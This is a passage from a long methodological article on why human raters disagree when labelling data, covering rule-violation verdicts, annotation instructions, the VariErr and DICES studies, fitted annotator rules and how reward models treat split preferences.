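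| Code | Features that break it | Extra violations when computed from features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| Meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
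| Comments | Negative remarks about sensitive characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

The computed verdicts were harsher under all four codes. The "any one of three" formula could be part of the reason, because small chances of ticking each box add up. If a dog is slightly big, slightly scruffy and slightly fierce, and a rater has an independent 20% chance of ticking each box, the rater will tick at least one 49% of the time. But the formula can't be the whole explanation, because raters who saw the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

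Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the average gap per item, regardless of direction, was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. A 10-point gap could arise by chance. Two groups of 20 people drawn from the same population would differ by about 13 points on average on an item that splits opinion evenly, and by about 8 points on one where only a tenth of people see a violation. The better evidence of a real difference is that the gaps tended to go in the same direction across thousands of items.

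The same caution applies to the results for individual items. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments, and the test could flag up to 5% of items by chance. Among contentious meals, those on which at least 20% of the raters' feature-based labels disagreed with the rest, the share was 63%. The evidence is therefore strong for meals and dogs, but for comments it rests on a small average difference.

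### What the controls rule out

Raters who had seen the rule also knew more about the setting. Without that context, a rater judging "high skin exposure" may picture a party rather than an office. So the researchers told a third group, again without showing them the rule, that the question was whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", or whether the dogs would suit small indoor spaces. This group's computed verdicts still differed from the direct ones. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference, so ignorance of the setting can't be the main cause of the gap.

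Asking whether an item *complied* with the code instead of whether it violated it made no significant difference. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that people dislike saying yes to an accusing question. It also didn't matter whether raters gave the verdict before or after reporting the features, which counts against the idea that people settle on a verdict and then adjust the facts to fit. The researchers ran both checks on only a subsample, so they could have missed small effects.

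The study doesn't control for layout, since the first group answered three questions per item while the second group's label came from a single question. Layout can matter even without a switch from factual questions to verdicts. In an experiment described in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), people labelled the same tweets for hate speech and offensive language, with the questions either on one screen or split over two, and this choice affected the models trained on their labels. Asking a single question, whether the dog had any of the three features, would have separated the effect of the layout from the effect of the rule.

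### Models trained on the two kinds of label

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against the direct verdicts. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often. The loss was as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For comments, training a small language model on direct verdicts instead of features improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the feature labels improved it by 2.1%.

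The models were tested against the direct verdicts, which gave those trained on such verdicts a built-in advantage. A school that wanted its dress code enforced to the letter might prefer the computed labels. The loss matters to developers who, like these researchers, want to reproduce the decisions people would make.

The models, ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT for text, are old and small. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with large language models, either as raters or as the models being trained. A better model would not necessarily fix the problem, because the difference is in the labels, and a more capable model may learn the harsher labels more accurately.

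The nearest recent test, *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026), compares verdicts computed from a language model's scores with verdicts that models gave directly. GPT-4.1 scored posts from 0 to 10 on six factors, including offensive wording, approval of harm and neutral reporting, and a formula with fixed thresholds turned the scores into verdicts. For example, a post counted as having harmful intent if it scored above 3 for both a harmful theme and approval of harm, and its approval score was more than 2 points higher than its score for neutral reporting. Four other models judged the same posts directly.

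Here direct verdicts were sometimes stricter than computed ones and sometimes more lenient. On comments from the dataset that Balagopalan and colleagues had also used, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 91% of those that the formula flagged for offensive wording, but it flagged so many others that the two agreed on only 57% of comments overall. For harmful intent, it flagged just 25% of the comments that the formula did. GPT-4.1 did the scoring and other models gave the verdicts, so some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between models. Having one model do both jobs would be closer to a repeat of the 2023 experiment.

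### Do raters give the benefit of the doubt?

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people judging whether a rule was violated resolve close calls in favour of whoever they are judging. Wrongly finding a violation could harm someone, while misdescribing a skirt is only a factual mistake, so raters may demand more certainty before they find a violation.

Independent evidence suggests that people avoid verdicts that imply blame. Turri and Blouw, in *Excuse Validation*, told people stories such as one about Doreen, who drives 60 miles an hour in a 55 zone because her speedometer is faulty. Across five such stories, only 56% of people agreed that the character had broken the rules. In a later experiment with two of the stories, people could choose between "unintentionally broke the rules" and "did not break the rules", and 91% chose the first. They evidently understood what had happened but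 were reluctant to describe it in words that sounded like criticism. In another experiment, 29 of 71 people said that a ship's technician had *not* broken the rules and then, on the next screen, that he had unintentionally broken them.

This supports only part of the suggestion. When Turri and Blouw described a chess player who took 45 seconds over a move despite a 30-second limit, and gave no detailed excuse, at least 95% of people said he had broken the rules. People seem to be lenient only when there is an excuse or some doubt about whether the limit was crossed. A photograph of a dog contains no excuse, so any leniency in the 2023 experiment probably came from doubt about the features.

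The pattern across the four codes also fits the suggestion badly. If raters were trying not to harm people, the gap should be widest when they judge somebody's clothes or words, but it was widest for meals and dogs. This isn't decisive, since a dog has an owner who could lose their home, and the meal photographs may have included more borderline cases. A direct test would vary the penalty, telling raters that a violation leads either to a friendly reminder or to eviction. If raters are giving people the benefit of the doubt, they should find fewer violations when the penalty is eviction.

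### Thresholds hidden in the features

Balagopalan and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that judging a violation is a "holistic process" and can't be neatly split into finding facts and applying a rule. If they are right, computing verdicts from features will keep producing some that people would not give, however carefully raters report the features.

Whether a dog is "large", an amount of fried food "significant" or the contact in a tackle "high" depends on a threshold, and raters may set that threshold differently according to what the answer is for. Someone asked whether a Labrador is large will probably compare it with other dogs and say yes. Someone deciding whether the same Labrador is allowed in an apartment that bans large dogs may think of the Great Danes the rule was presumably meant for and decide that it isn't large.

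The researchers anticipated part of this. They accept that their features were subjective but argue that, if subjectivity were the only factor, equal shares of both groups would see a feature. That holds only if people use the same threshold for "large" whichever question they are asked, and the researchers' own results suggest that people don't. The control for context doesn't settle the matter either, because raters who knew about the small indoor spaces still didn't know that ticking "large" would count against the dog.

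The experiment shows that labels for vague features collected for one question cannot safely be used to answer another. Whether the same is true of measurable features remains open. The researchers could have tested this with a rule against dogs over 20 kilograms, showing raters the weight, or a rule about skirts that end above the knee. The near-unanimous answers about the 30-second chess limit suggest that most of the gap would disappear. Balagopalan and colleagues call for experiments that vary how subjective the features are.

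Splitting a verdict has also worked in a harder setting. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, wanted people without legal training to label posts that would be punishable under European Union law. In a trial with 156 invented posts, some raters read the German criminal provision and judged directly whether each post was punishable. Others answered a series of smaller questions, such as whether the post targeted a group defined by religion or nationality and whether it incited violence, and software derived the verdict. Raters who answered the smaller questions agreed more with one another and with public prosecutors. But the questions also spelled out parts of the law that the other raters had to interpret for themselves, so splitting the verdict may not explain all of the improvement.

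Their larger dataset shows which parts were hard. The researchers compared two lay raters and a lawyer in pairs:

| Question | Kappa across the three pairs |
|---|---|
| Does the post target a protected group? | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| Does it incite violence? | 0.56 to 0.74 |
| Does it incite hatred? | 0.00 to 0.39 |
| Is it punishable (derived by software)? | 0.33 to 0.43 |

No rater interpreted anything at the last step, so the disagreement about punishability must have come from the earlier answers. Zufall and colleagues' comment that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation therefore can't be quite right. Interpretation most likely entered in the answers about "inciting hatred". Kappa is also lower because few posts incited hatred and few were punishable.

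The models trained on this data show the same trade-off as before. A model trained to predict punishability directly found 28% of the punishable posts, and 69% of the posts it flagged were punishable. A combination of models for the separate questions found 43% of the punishable posts, but only 41% of the posts it flagged were punishable. This split approach was again harsher, although its overall score was slightly better.

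Writing down thresholds and exceptions can reduce this kind of harshness. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, had AI models moderate posts from the social network Bluesky. Models given only each category's name and a short description flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging. When two of the models still disagreed about whether a post was rude, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it.

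But precise features don't answer the whole objection, because a rule can give the wrong result even when nobody doubts the facts. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) used the example of a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent noisy disturbances. One blind customer brings a well-trained guide dog, and another customer brings a badly behaved monkey. "Is there a dog?" is a precise question, but it gives the intuitively wrong answer in both cases. The judgements of both people and 13 language models depended on the rule's wording and its purpose. This was also true for new stories written after the training data of the models tested on them had been collected.

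A developer can add questions about guide dogs, then noise, then monkeys. Each addition fixes a known failure, but Fuller's truck on its pedestal shows why the list may never be complete, because there will always be a case the drafters didn't imagine. The strong claim therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that people can split most verdicts into facts and a rule, but no fixed list of facts will cover them all.

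This is a reason to keep the verdict question alongside the factual ones. The football officials who reported contact and intent also chose the sanction themselves, rather than having it computed from those answers. A labelling project can do the same, then apply the rule to the feature answers and compare the two verdicts. Items on which the verdicts differ are worth reading, since they should reveal either a vague threshold or a missing exception. Neither verdict will be more accurate in every case. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) found that when AI models graded other models' answers, judging the whole answer worked better on two datasets, and breaking it into separate claims did at least as well on another.

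### Whose standard the rater applies

A developer also has to decide whose standard raters should use. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. *Descriptive* instructions invite raters to give their own beliefs, so the labels work like a survey. *Prescriptive* instructions require raters to apply one standard, set out in written guidelines, so that a company can train a model to apply its policy. If raters disagree under prescriptive instructions, a rater has made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear. Disagreement under descriptive instructions may be what the researchers wanted to measure, although it is hard to tell apart from careless errors. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets on subjective topics follow neither approach properly, so the labels neither survey opinion nor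 apply a consistent policy.

They tested the difference with 60 British online workers and 200 tweets, choosing only tweets on which earlier raters had split two to one. Three groups of 20 people each labelled all the tweets:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 74% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 94% | 0.78 |
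| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 73% | 0.15 |

The kappas are comparable, because the figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.7 in every group. Detailed guidelines made a large difference, while a short definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, made none. People who have to decide for themselves what "abusive" means apparently fall back on their own views. One flaw in the comparison is that the detailed guidelines group was also told to ignore their personal feelings, and the short definition group wasn't. That instruction may have contributed, but it seems unlikely to account for most of a gap this large.

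Balagopalan and colleagues class both kinds of instruction as descriptive because they use the word differently from Röttger and colleagues. Röttger and colleagues classify instructions by whose standard the rater applies, while Balagopalan and colleagues classify them by whether the rater describes the item or judges whether it breaks a rule. On their view, "Is this hateful?" and "Does this meet the criteria for hate speech?" both ask whether a post has some property, even if a subjective one, without telling the rater that a policy forbids it.

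For the prescriptive question, the distinction is small. Deciding whether a post meets written criteria is already a verdict in the ordinary sense, and a rater can easily guess what happens to hate speech. Neither experiment tested whether leaving out any mention of a violation changes people's answers. A simple test would give everyone the same guidelines, then ask half whether a post meets the criteria and half whether it violates the policy.

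Suppose someone writes on a forum, "Pensioners shouldn't be driving. They're a menace." Two raters are asked for their personal opinions. One finds the comment hateful because it dismisses a whole generation, and the other reads it as an ordinary complaint about traffic. Both have answered correctly, and the developer has learned that people judge the comment differently.

The same two raters could instead work from detailed guidelines on hate speech, under which age is a protected characteristic and calling a group dangerous counts as abuse. Both should then answer yes, including the one who thinks the comment is harmless. If they still disagree, either a rater has misread the guidelines or the guidelines are missing a rule, perhaps on whether wanting people off the road is an insult or a view on road safety.

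Finally, the raters could read the forum rule that Balagopalan and colleagues wrote, which bans negative comments about race, gender, religion or "other sensitive personal characteristics", and judge whether the comment violates it. One rater may accept that the comment is negative and concerns age, but still say no because a complaint about driving doesn't seem to be what the rule is for. If the question had been only whether the comment contained negative remarks about a sensitive characteristic, the same rater might have ticked yes, and the software would have recorded a violation.

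If 20 raters split 12 to 8 on that last question, the count won't show whether they disagreed about age, the word "menace" or the purpose of the rule. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they relied on for each item, information that most labelling projects lose. If most of the 12 cited the clause on sensitive characteristics and most of the 8 said that age was not one, the forum could settle the dispute by adding a word to the rule.

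## Finding the cause of a disagreement in existing labels

Many labelling projects keep only the raters' answers. By the time somebody notices a disagreement, it is too late to add factual questions to the form. To look for the cause, the developer can instead ask raters to explain their labels and see whether they still defend those labels later, or work out from each rater's past labels what rule the rater seems to follow.

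### Asking raters to defend their labels

Much of the research on stated reasons uses a task called natural language inference. A rater reads one sentence, assumes it is true, and decides whether a second sentence is then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Raters often disagree even though the two sentences give them all the information they need.

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, studied the sentences themselves to find out why raters disagreed. In one example, a speaker complains that a venue, apparently a baseball stadium, isn't large enough and that about 40,000 people squeezed in. Raters judged how this relates to a second sentence, which states that the venue doesn't hold many people. Three of five chose entailment and two chose contradiction. They all saw the same number, so they were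 disagreeing about whether 40,000 is "many".

Jiang and de Marneffe sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories in three groups. Some disagreements come from unclear meaning, as with the word "many". Others come from gaps in the guidelines, which don't explain, for instance, how a question can be true or false. The rest come from raters' habits, such as overlooking small additions. In one example, the second sentence repeated a statistic from the first but added "said the report". The first sentence hadn't mentioned a report, but 97 of 100 people still chose entailment.

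Two analysts who sorted the same 110 pairs agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69). But they were inferring the raters' reasons, and Jiang and de Marneffe acknowledge that it is hard to be certain what raters had in mind. The split between labels doesn't show their reasons either. If 60 people choose entailment and 40 choose neutral, they may all think the second sentence is probably true but disagree about whether "probably" is enough for entailment, or they may have read the first sentence in two different ways.

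For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 sentence pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. One was a researcher on the project and three were master's students in computational linguistics. They could choose more than one label for a pair and wrote a sentence to explain each choice, producing 1,933 explanations in total. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without the writers' names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. Unlike the retina specialists who adjudicated photographs, they did not have to agree on one answer.

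Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accept their own explanations for it. If at least one of them does, the label is valid, so a pair can have two or three valid labels.

One pair begins with "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility." In the second sentence, these students "will be delighted to see how sad it truly is". One rater chose entailment, because savouring something implies delight. Two chose neutral, and one of them pointed out that the students might be either delighted or tortured by what they saw. The fourth chose contradiction, explaining that "savor" means to understand, not to enjoy.

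In the second round, the fourth rater rejected their own explanation for contradiction and nobody else accepted it, so that label was an error. The rater who had chosen entailment stood by it, as did one of the two who had chosen neutral, so both of those labels were valid. The other neutral rater switched to entailment. A majority vote in the first round would have picked neutral, hiding both the error and the fact that entailment was also valid.

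Across all 500 pairs, the results were:

| | All labels | Labels that their authors still defended | Labels that at least two of the other three raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per pair | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Counting each distinct label once per pair, the raters had given the 500 pairs 878 labels, of which 129 (15%) were errors. (Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that raters identified errors in 188 pairs. That figure must include every pair with a rejected explanation, because 129 errors can affect at most 129 pairs.) At least a quarter of the pairs still had more than one valid label, so errors explain only part of the disagreement.

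The rise in alpha to 0.69 is weak evidence that the method works, because removing labels that other raters reject is almost certain to increase agreement. The rise to 0.50 is more informative, because in that case the raters were judging their own work.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether they could have found the errors with less work. An earlier project had collected 100 people's labels for each pair. Of the 100 labels that were least popular with those people, only 35 were errors. An unpopular label was more likely than average to be a mistake, but the person who gave it usually still defended it a month later. Using the other three raters' judgements of the explanations worked better, and 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels were errors. GPT-4, now an old model, found 46 by reading the explanations. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write the explanations as well as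 check them.

### What a defended label proves

Weber-Genzel and colleagues trust the rater who gave a label over the other raters, and one of their examples supports this choice. It pairs the statement that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents with the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater labeled the pair a contradiction because the first statement mentioned cents and not $5. That rater later rejected this explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. The rater was right to reject it, since a minimum price doesn't limit the maximum, and a vote among the other three would have kept the error.

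But before changing their mind, the author had the chance to read two explanations making that point. The first answer may have been a slip that the author would have corrected anyway, or the other raters may have persuaded them. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by having raters label the pairs again before seeing any explanations. In the work that Xu and Jurgens cite, raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time, so many labels might change without any persuasion.

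The definition also misses mistakes that raters don't recognize. If the fourth rater had still believed that "savor" means "understand", the "contradiction" label would have counted as valid. A rater who has misunderstood the instructions can also defend every label. Reading the explanations might reveal the misunderstanding, but counting how many raters stand by their labels would not.

Stated reasons may also be rationalisations. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that people often can't accurately report how they made a decision, citing 1977 work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Chew and colleagues consider the VariErr explanations safer because the raters wrote them while labelling. These raters didn't have to rely on memory, but a rater can still choose a label on instinct and invent a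 reason afterwards.

Raters may think of an explanation only after choosing a label, which makes explanations less reliable for finding the cause of a disagreement. Jiang and de Marneffe noticed that people tend to choose entailment when two sentences share many words. A rater who does this is unlikely to write "the sentences looked similar", so the habit wouldn't show up in the explanations. The timing hardly matters for deciding whether a label is defensible, because an argument for entailment can be good no matter when the rater thought of it.

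### Separating the item from the rater

Chew and colleagues used the VariErr data to test their model of labels as measurements. Since "entailment" and "neutral" are not numbers that can be added up, they put the model's terms into a formula for the probability that rater *i* labels item *j* correctly on occasion *t*:

P(correct) = F(μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ)

μ is the true label, β the difficulty of the item, ρ the rater's stable tendency and σ the rater's momentary error. F is a curve that turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1. The version without a single true label replaces μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the gap between rater *i*'s settled reading of the item and the shared reading.

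They then fitted three statistical models. One treats a label as wrong if it differs from the consensus, meaning the label that received the most approval in the second round. Another treats it as wrong if its own author later rejected the explanation. The third predicts whether a judge will accept an explanation:

log-odds of acceptance = α + writer + judge + item + pairing of writer and judge

The pairing term is meant to detect raters who understand each other unusually well. The table shows each factor's standard deviation on the log-odds scale. A larger value means the factor made more difference.

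| What the model predicts | Item | Writer | Judge | Pairing | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 | – | – | 0.22 |
| The author rejects their own explanation | 0.05 | 1.19 (writer and judge are the same person) | – | – | – |
| A judge accepts an explanation | 0.97 | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.48 | – |

The 1.19 is a large difference, which implies that a typical rater rejects about 7% of their own explanations, while a rater one standard deviation stricter rejects about 21%. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between raters, and that developers should keep this variation in the data instead of reducing it to a consensus.

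The third model separates the effect of who wrote an explanation, which is small (0.13), from the effect of who judged it, which is large (1.08). The 1.19 therefore probably comes mainly from differences in how readily the four raters said that an explanation made sense. A strict judge doesn't necessarily read English differently from a lenient one. Strictness is also a problem for VariErr's definition of error, because a rater who judges their own work strictly will appear to have made more mistakes.

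The variation between items (0.97) was nearly as large as the variation between judges, so the data don't clearly favour individual truths over a shared one. The pairing term is the best evidence that some raters share a way of reading. But in four of the 16 pairings, raters judged their own explanations, and a preference for one's own work would increase the figure. Chew and colleagues also point out that two raters may agree because they share a bad shortcut. With only four raters, every estimate of how much raters differ is rough.

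Two of the other results are weaker than they look. Labels on ambiguous items had nine times the odds of differing from the consensus, but Chew and colleagues called an item ambiguous if raters had accepted more than one label for it, so the result comes close to restating that raters disagreed. Features that software can measure without the raters, such as sentence length and shared words, predicted almost nothing. The two occasions behind the "occasion" figure are two ways of scoring the same label. Nobody labelled the same pair twice, so the figure does not measure momentary slips. Testing that part of the theory would require raters to repeat the task.

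### Inferring each rater's rule

Asking raters for their reasons is slow. The four VariErr raters spent about 41 hours each, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per sentence pair. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer a rater's reasons from existing labels. They call the result an *Annotator Policy Model*, a simple rule that imitates one rater.

Raters can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is safe for three reasons. An *operational failure* occurs when a rater misunderstands the task or carries it out badly, and a developer can respond with better training and quality control. *Policy ambiguity* means that the safety policy's wording can be read in more than one way, and the developer can respond by making it clearer. *Value pluralism* means that raters hold different views about what is harmful, and the developer can respond with a discussion about whose views to include. Policy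 ambiguity corresponds to interpretive disagreement, and value pluralism to value disagreement. Operational failure is broader than factual disagreement, since it includes raters who see everything correctly but answer the wrong question.

The method begins with a list of concepts. Oesterling and colleagues had GPT-4o list the words and phrases relevant to safety in a dataset of chatbot conversations, then merged similar entries. This left 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition". Software then marks each concept as present or absent in each text. The concepts are meant to record only what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful, so that any difference between two raters' rules comes from the raters' own judgement.

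Next, the researchers fit a rule to each rater's labels. One version gives every concept a weight and adds up the weights of the concepts that are present:

P(unsafe) = logistic(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ), with every w at least 0

Each x is 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The other version is a list of conditions, and a text is unsafe if it meets any one of them. In the list fitted to GPT-4o's own ratings, one condition was "weaponry" alone, and another was "drug types" combined with "exchange of goods or services".

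Finally, the researchers compare two raters by removing everything their rules have in common. What remains should show where the raters differ.

In both versions, concepts can only make a text less safe. Oesterling and colleagues chose this to avoid absurd rules, such as one in which mentioning food makes a text safer. But it also makes exceptions hard to represent. Their example of an ambiguous policy is a ban on offensive language that doesn't say whether a teacher may quote some. Suppose one rater allows such quotations and another does not. The obvious description of the first rater's rule is "offensive language, unless it is educational", but the method can't express that exception directly. It could capture the difference only if the list happened to contain a narrower concept, such as offensive language used as an insult.

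### How well the rules imitate raters

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five AI models acting as raters. On texts not used in the fitting, the rules matched the AI raters' labels 71% to 83% of the time across two datasets. The paper's abstract reports over 80%, which is true of three of the five raters on one dataset. Accuracy can overstate how well a rule works when most texts are safe, because a rule that never reports a problem will also be right most of the time. The rules caught 47% to 78% of the texts that the AI raters had called unsafe.

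These figures are more worrying given how rarely the raters disagreed. On the dataset about drugs and weapons, any two AI raters disagreed on only 10% to 20% of the texts. One AI rater's labels therefore predicted a second rater's labels about as well as the rule fitted to the second rater did, and often better. A rule that gets a fifth of a rater's labels wrong may still show broadly what the rater objects to, but it could easily miss the cases on which two raters disagree.

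The method did find large differences that the researchers had planted. They told GPT-4o to label texts as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The concepts found only in Alice's rule all concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons. This shows that the comparison can work, but the test was easy because the concept list included many concepts about drugs and weapons and the two raters disagreed about whole subjects.

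In a third test, the researchers took a text that an AI rater had called unsafe and had GPT-4o remove the concepts responsible, according to the fitted rule, with as few changes as possible. If the rule correctly captures why the rater called the text unsafe, the rater should call the edited version safe. The rules' predictions matched the raters' labels on a majority of the edited texts.

One edit turned instructions for shipping a bomb into instructions for shipping a gift. Any sensible rater would change their verdict after that edit, so the result is little evidence for one rater's rule over another's. A better test would remove a concept that appears in Alice's rule but not in Bob's, and check whether only Alice changes her verdict. Some edits also changed too little. In one, GPT-4o left a recipe for a petrol bomb almost unchanged but added a note that it was fictional, and the AI rater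 accepted it.

### What the rules showed about 123 people

The human labels came from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 123 people in the United States, with a mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups. Each person rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. It is unusual for every rater to judge every conversation, and this makes the raters much easier to compare. Safety experts also labelled each conversation.

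Oesterling and colleagues fitted a rule to each person's labels and another to the experts' labels, then looked for conditions that appeared only in the person's rule. They found three patterns:

| What some raters treated as unsafe | Oesterling and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|
| The user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely | Operational failure: the raters judged the whole conversation instead of the reply |
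| The chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user | Policy ambiguity: the policy didn't settle whether deflecting is enough |
| The chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic | Policy ambiguity: the policy didn't cover such questions |

The rating form suggests another explanation. It highlighted the chatbot's last reply, but Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as being about whether *the conversation* contained harmful content, bias or misinformation. A rater who answered yes because of the user's message may have read the question correctly. In that case, the form was at fault, and retraining the rater would not fix the problem.

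The form also listed "engaging in or downplaying any controversial topic" as a reason to call a conversation unsafe. A chatbot that asks a follow-up question about such a topic is arguably engaging in it, and one that changes the subject is arguably downplaying it. Some of these raters may have been applying the written policy more literally than the experts did. The dataset could help check this because it includes each rater's answers to 16 specific questions. Oesterling and colleagues used only the overall verdict, which was "unsafe" if a rater had said yes to any of the 16. If the raters who objected to follow-up questions had mostly said yes to the question about controversial topics, a clause of the policy supported their verdict.

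The comparison also covered only conditions that appear in a rater's rule but not in the experts' rule. Such conditions can explain why a rater was stricter than the experts, but not why a rater was more lenient, which was the more common kind of dispute. The experts and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these (30% of the total) the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". Looking for conditions that appear only in the experts' rule might have revealed more.

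Some apparent misunderstandings of the task may have been carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Oesterling and colleagues describe their data as all 43,050 ratings, which include those from the 19 excluded raters.

### Groups with different rules

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most millennials called this unsafe, but raters from Generation X and older were more likely to accept it. The rule fitted to millennials' labels included a condition combining false claims, a kind tone and a change of subject. In another conversation, the chatbot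 appeared to recommend tea for a cough. College-educated raters tended to call that unsafe, while those with no more than a high-school education tended to call it safe.

These differences may be smaller than they seem. The dataset includes 36 millennials and 31 people from Generation X or older. If 19 of the millennials (53%) and 15 of the older raters (48%) called a conversation unsafe, the two groups would have opposite majority labels.

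The conditions can also fit by chance. The one that captured the cough conversation combined four concepts, and the researchers' list of 54 concepts for this dataset allows more than 300,000 such combinations. With only 350 conversations, some combinations will match a group's labels by luck. When the researchers refitted the weighted version of their rules to random subsets of the data, most of the weights stayed stable, which is reassuring. But they don't report accuracy for individual raters on conversations kept out of the fitting, a test that would expose accidental matches.

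### One list of facts for every rater

The method depends on the concepts being factual, but several of the 54 are not, including "model: kind and empathetic", "non-violent unethical behavior" and "manipulative or coordinated misinformation". Each contains a threshold someone has to set, like "large" in the apartment's rule about dogs. An AI model, Qwen3-4B, set these thresholds for everyone by labeling which concepts were present in each conversation. If it labeled a reply as kind but a rater found it sarcastic, the fitted rule would describe the rater as objecting to kindness.

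Even with a perfectly factual list, the method cannot detect factual disagreement, because it assumes that all raters noticed the same things. Suppose a rater skims long conversations and often misses a slur near the end. The software marks the slur as present but the rater labels the conversation "safe", so the fitted rule makes the rater appear to tolerate slurs. A developer might then discuss values with the rater, who only needed to read more slowly. Asking a few raters to point to the slur would reveal the mistake.

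Neither method checks for partisan labels. A partisan rater can still defend a label months later, so VariErr would count it as valid. A fitted rule could reveal partisanship if the concept list recorded which side a text favours, but none of the 54 concepts mentions political parties. A rater who excused insults against one party and condemned the same insults against the other would therefore just seem inconsistent.

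### Ambiguity or values?

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and value pluralism can be hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. They also write that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. The researchers had to interpret the fitted rules to sort them into the three causes.

Oesterling and colleagues' own findings show how uncertain this step is. They called it policy ambiguity when individual raters objected to a chatbot that changed the subject, but presented it as a difference in values when the millennial majority objected to a chatbot that switched from the flat Earth to Mount Everest. The two patterns look much the same in the labels. If a policy doesn't mention deflection, many raters will fill the gap with their own values, as Hart's park keepers do with the toy car.

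A developer could separate disagreements about a policy's wording from disagreements about values by asking raters whether the policy allows deflection and whether it should. If raters disagree only about the first question, the problem is the wording, and rewriting the policy may solve it. If they agree that the policy allows deflection but disagree about whether it should, their dispute is about values, and a clearer policy won't resolve it.

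A developer could use fitted rules to search tens of thousands of labels for raters who seem to object to deflection, then ask those raters to explain a dozen of their verdicts. If a rater writes that the user said something racist, the rater was probably judging the user's message. If a rater writes that a chatbot should never let a false claim pass, the developer can ask that rater the second question.

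## Preference labels and reward models

The training data for an ordinary reward model record only which of two answers each rater chose, not why. A 60 to 40 split therefore looks the same whether the raters were unsure, had missed something, or belonged to groups with opposing views.

### What becomes of a 60–40 split

The Bradley–Terry formula, which most reward models use, gives each answer a score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

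P(a rater prefers A to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 0 or 1 as the gap between them widens. The probability depends only on that gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

If 60 of 100 raters choose A over B, the reward gap that best fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether all 100 found the answers almost equally good and each had a 60% chance of choosing A, or 60 were certain that A is better and 40 were certain that B is. This small gap matches individual raters' opinions only in the first case.

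A developer could tell whether a 60/40 split comes from unsure raters or from two groups with firm, opposing preferences by asking the same raters again a few weeks later. Unsure raters who each pick the more popular response with 60% probability would repeat their choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while raters with firm preferences would nearly always repeat theirs.

A chatbot trained on these scores learns to favour A whether the raters were unsure or split into two camps. This does little harm if they were unsure. If they were split, 40% of users get an answer they are sure is worse, when a third answer might have satisfied everyone. Developers who keep only the majority's choice exaggerate A's lead further. The data then show A always winning, so a larger gap between the two answers' scores always fits the data better.

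### Why confidence is a bad weight

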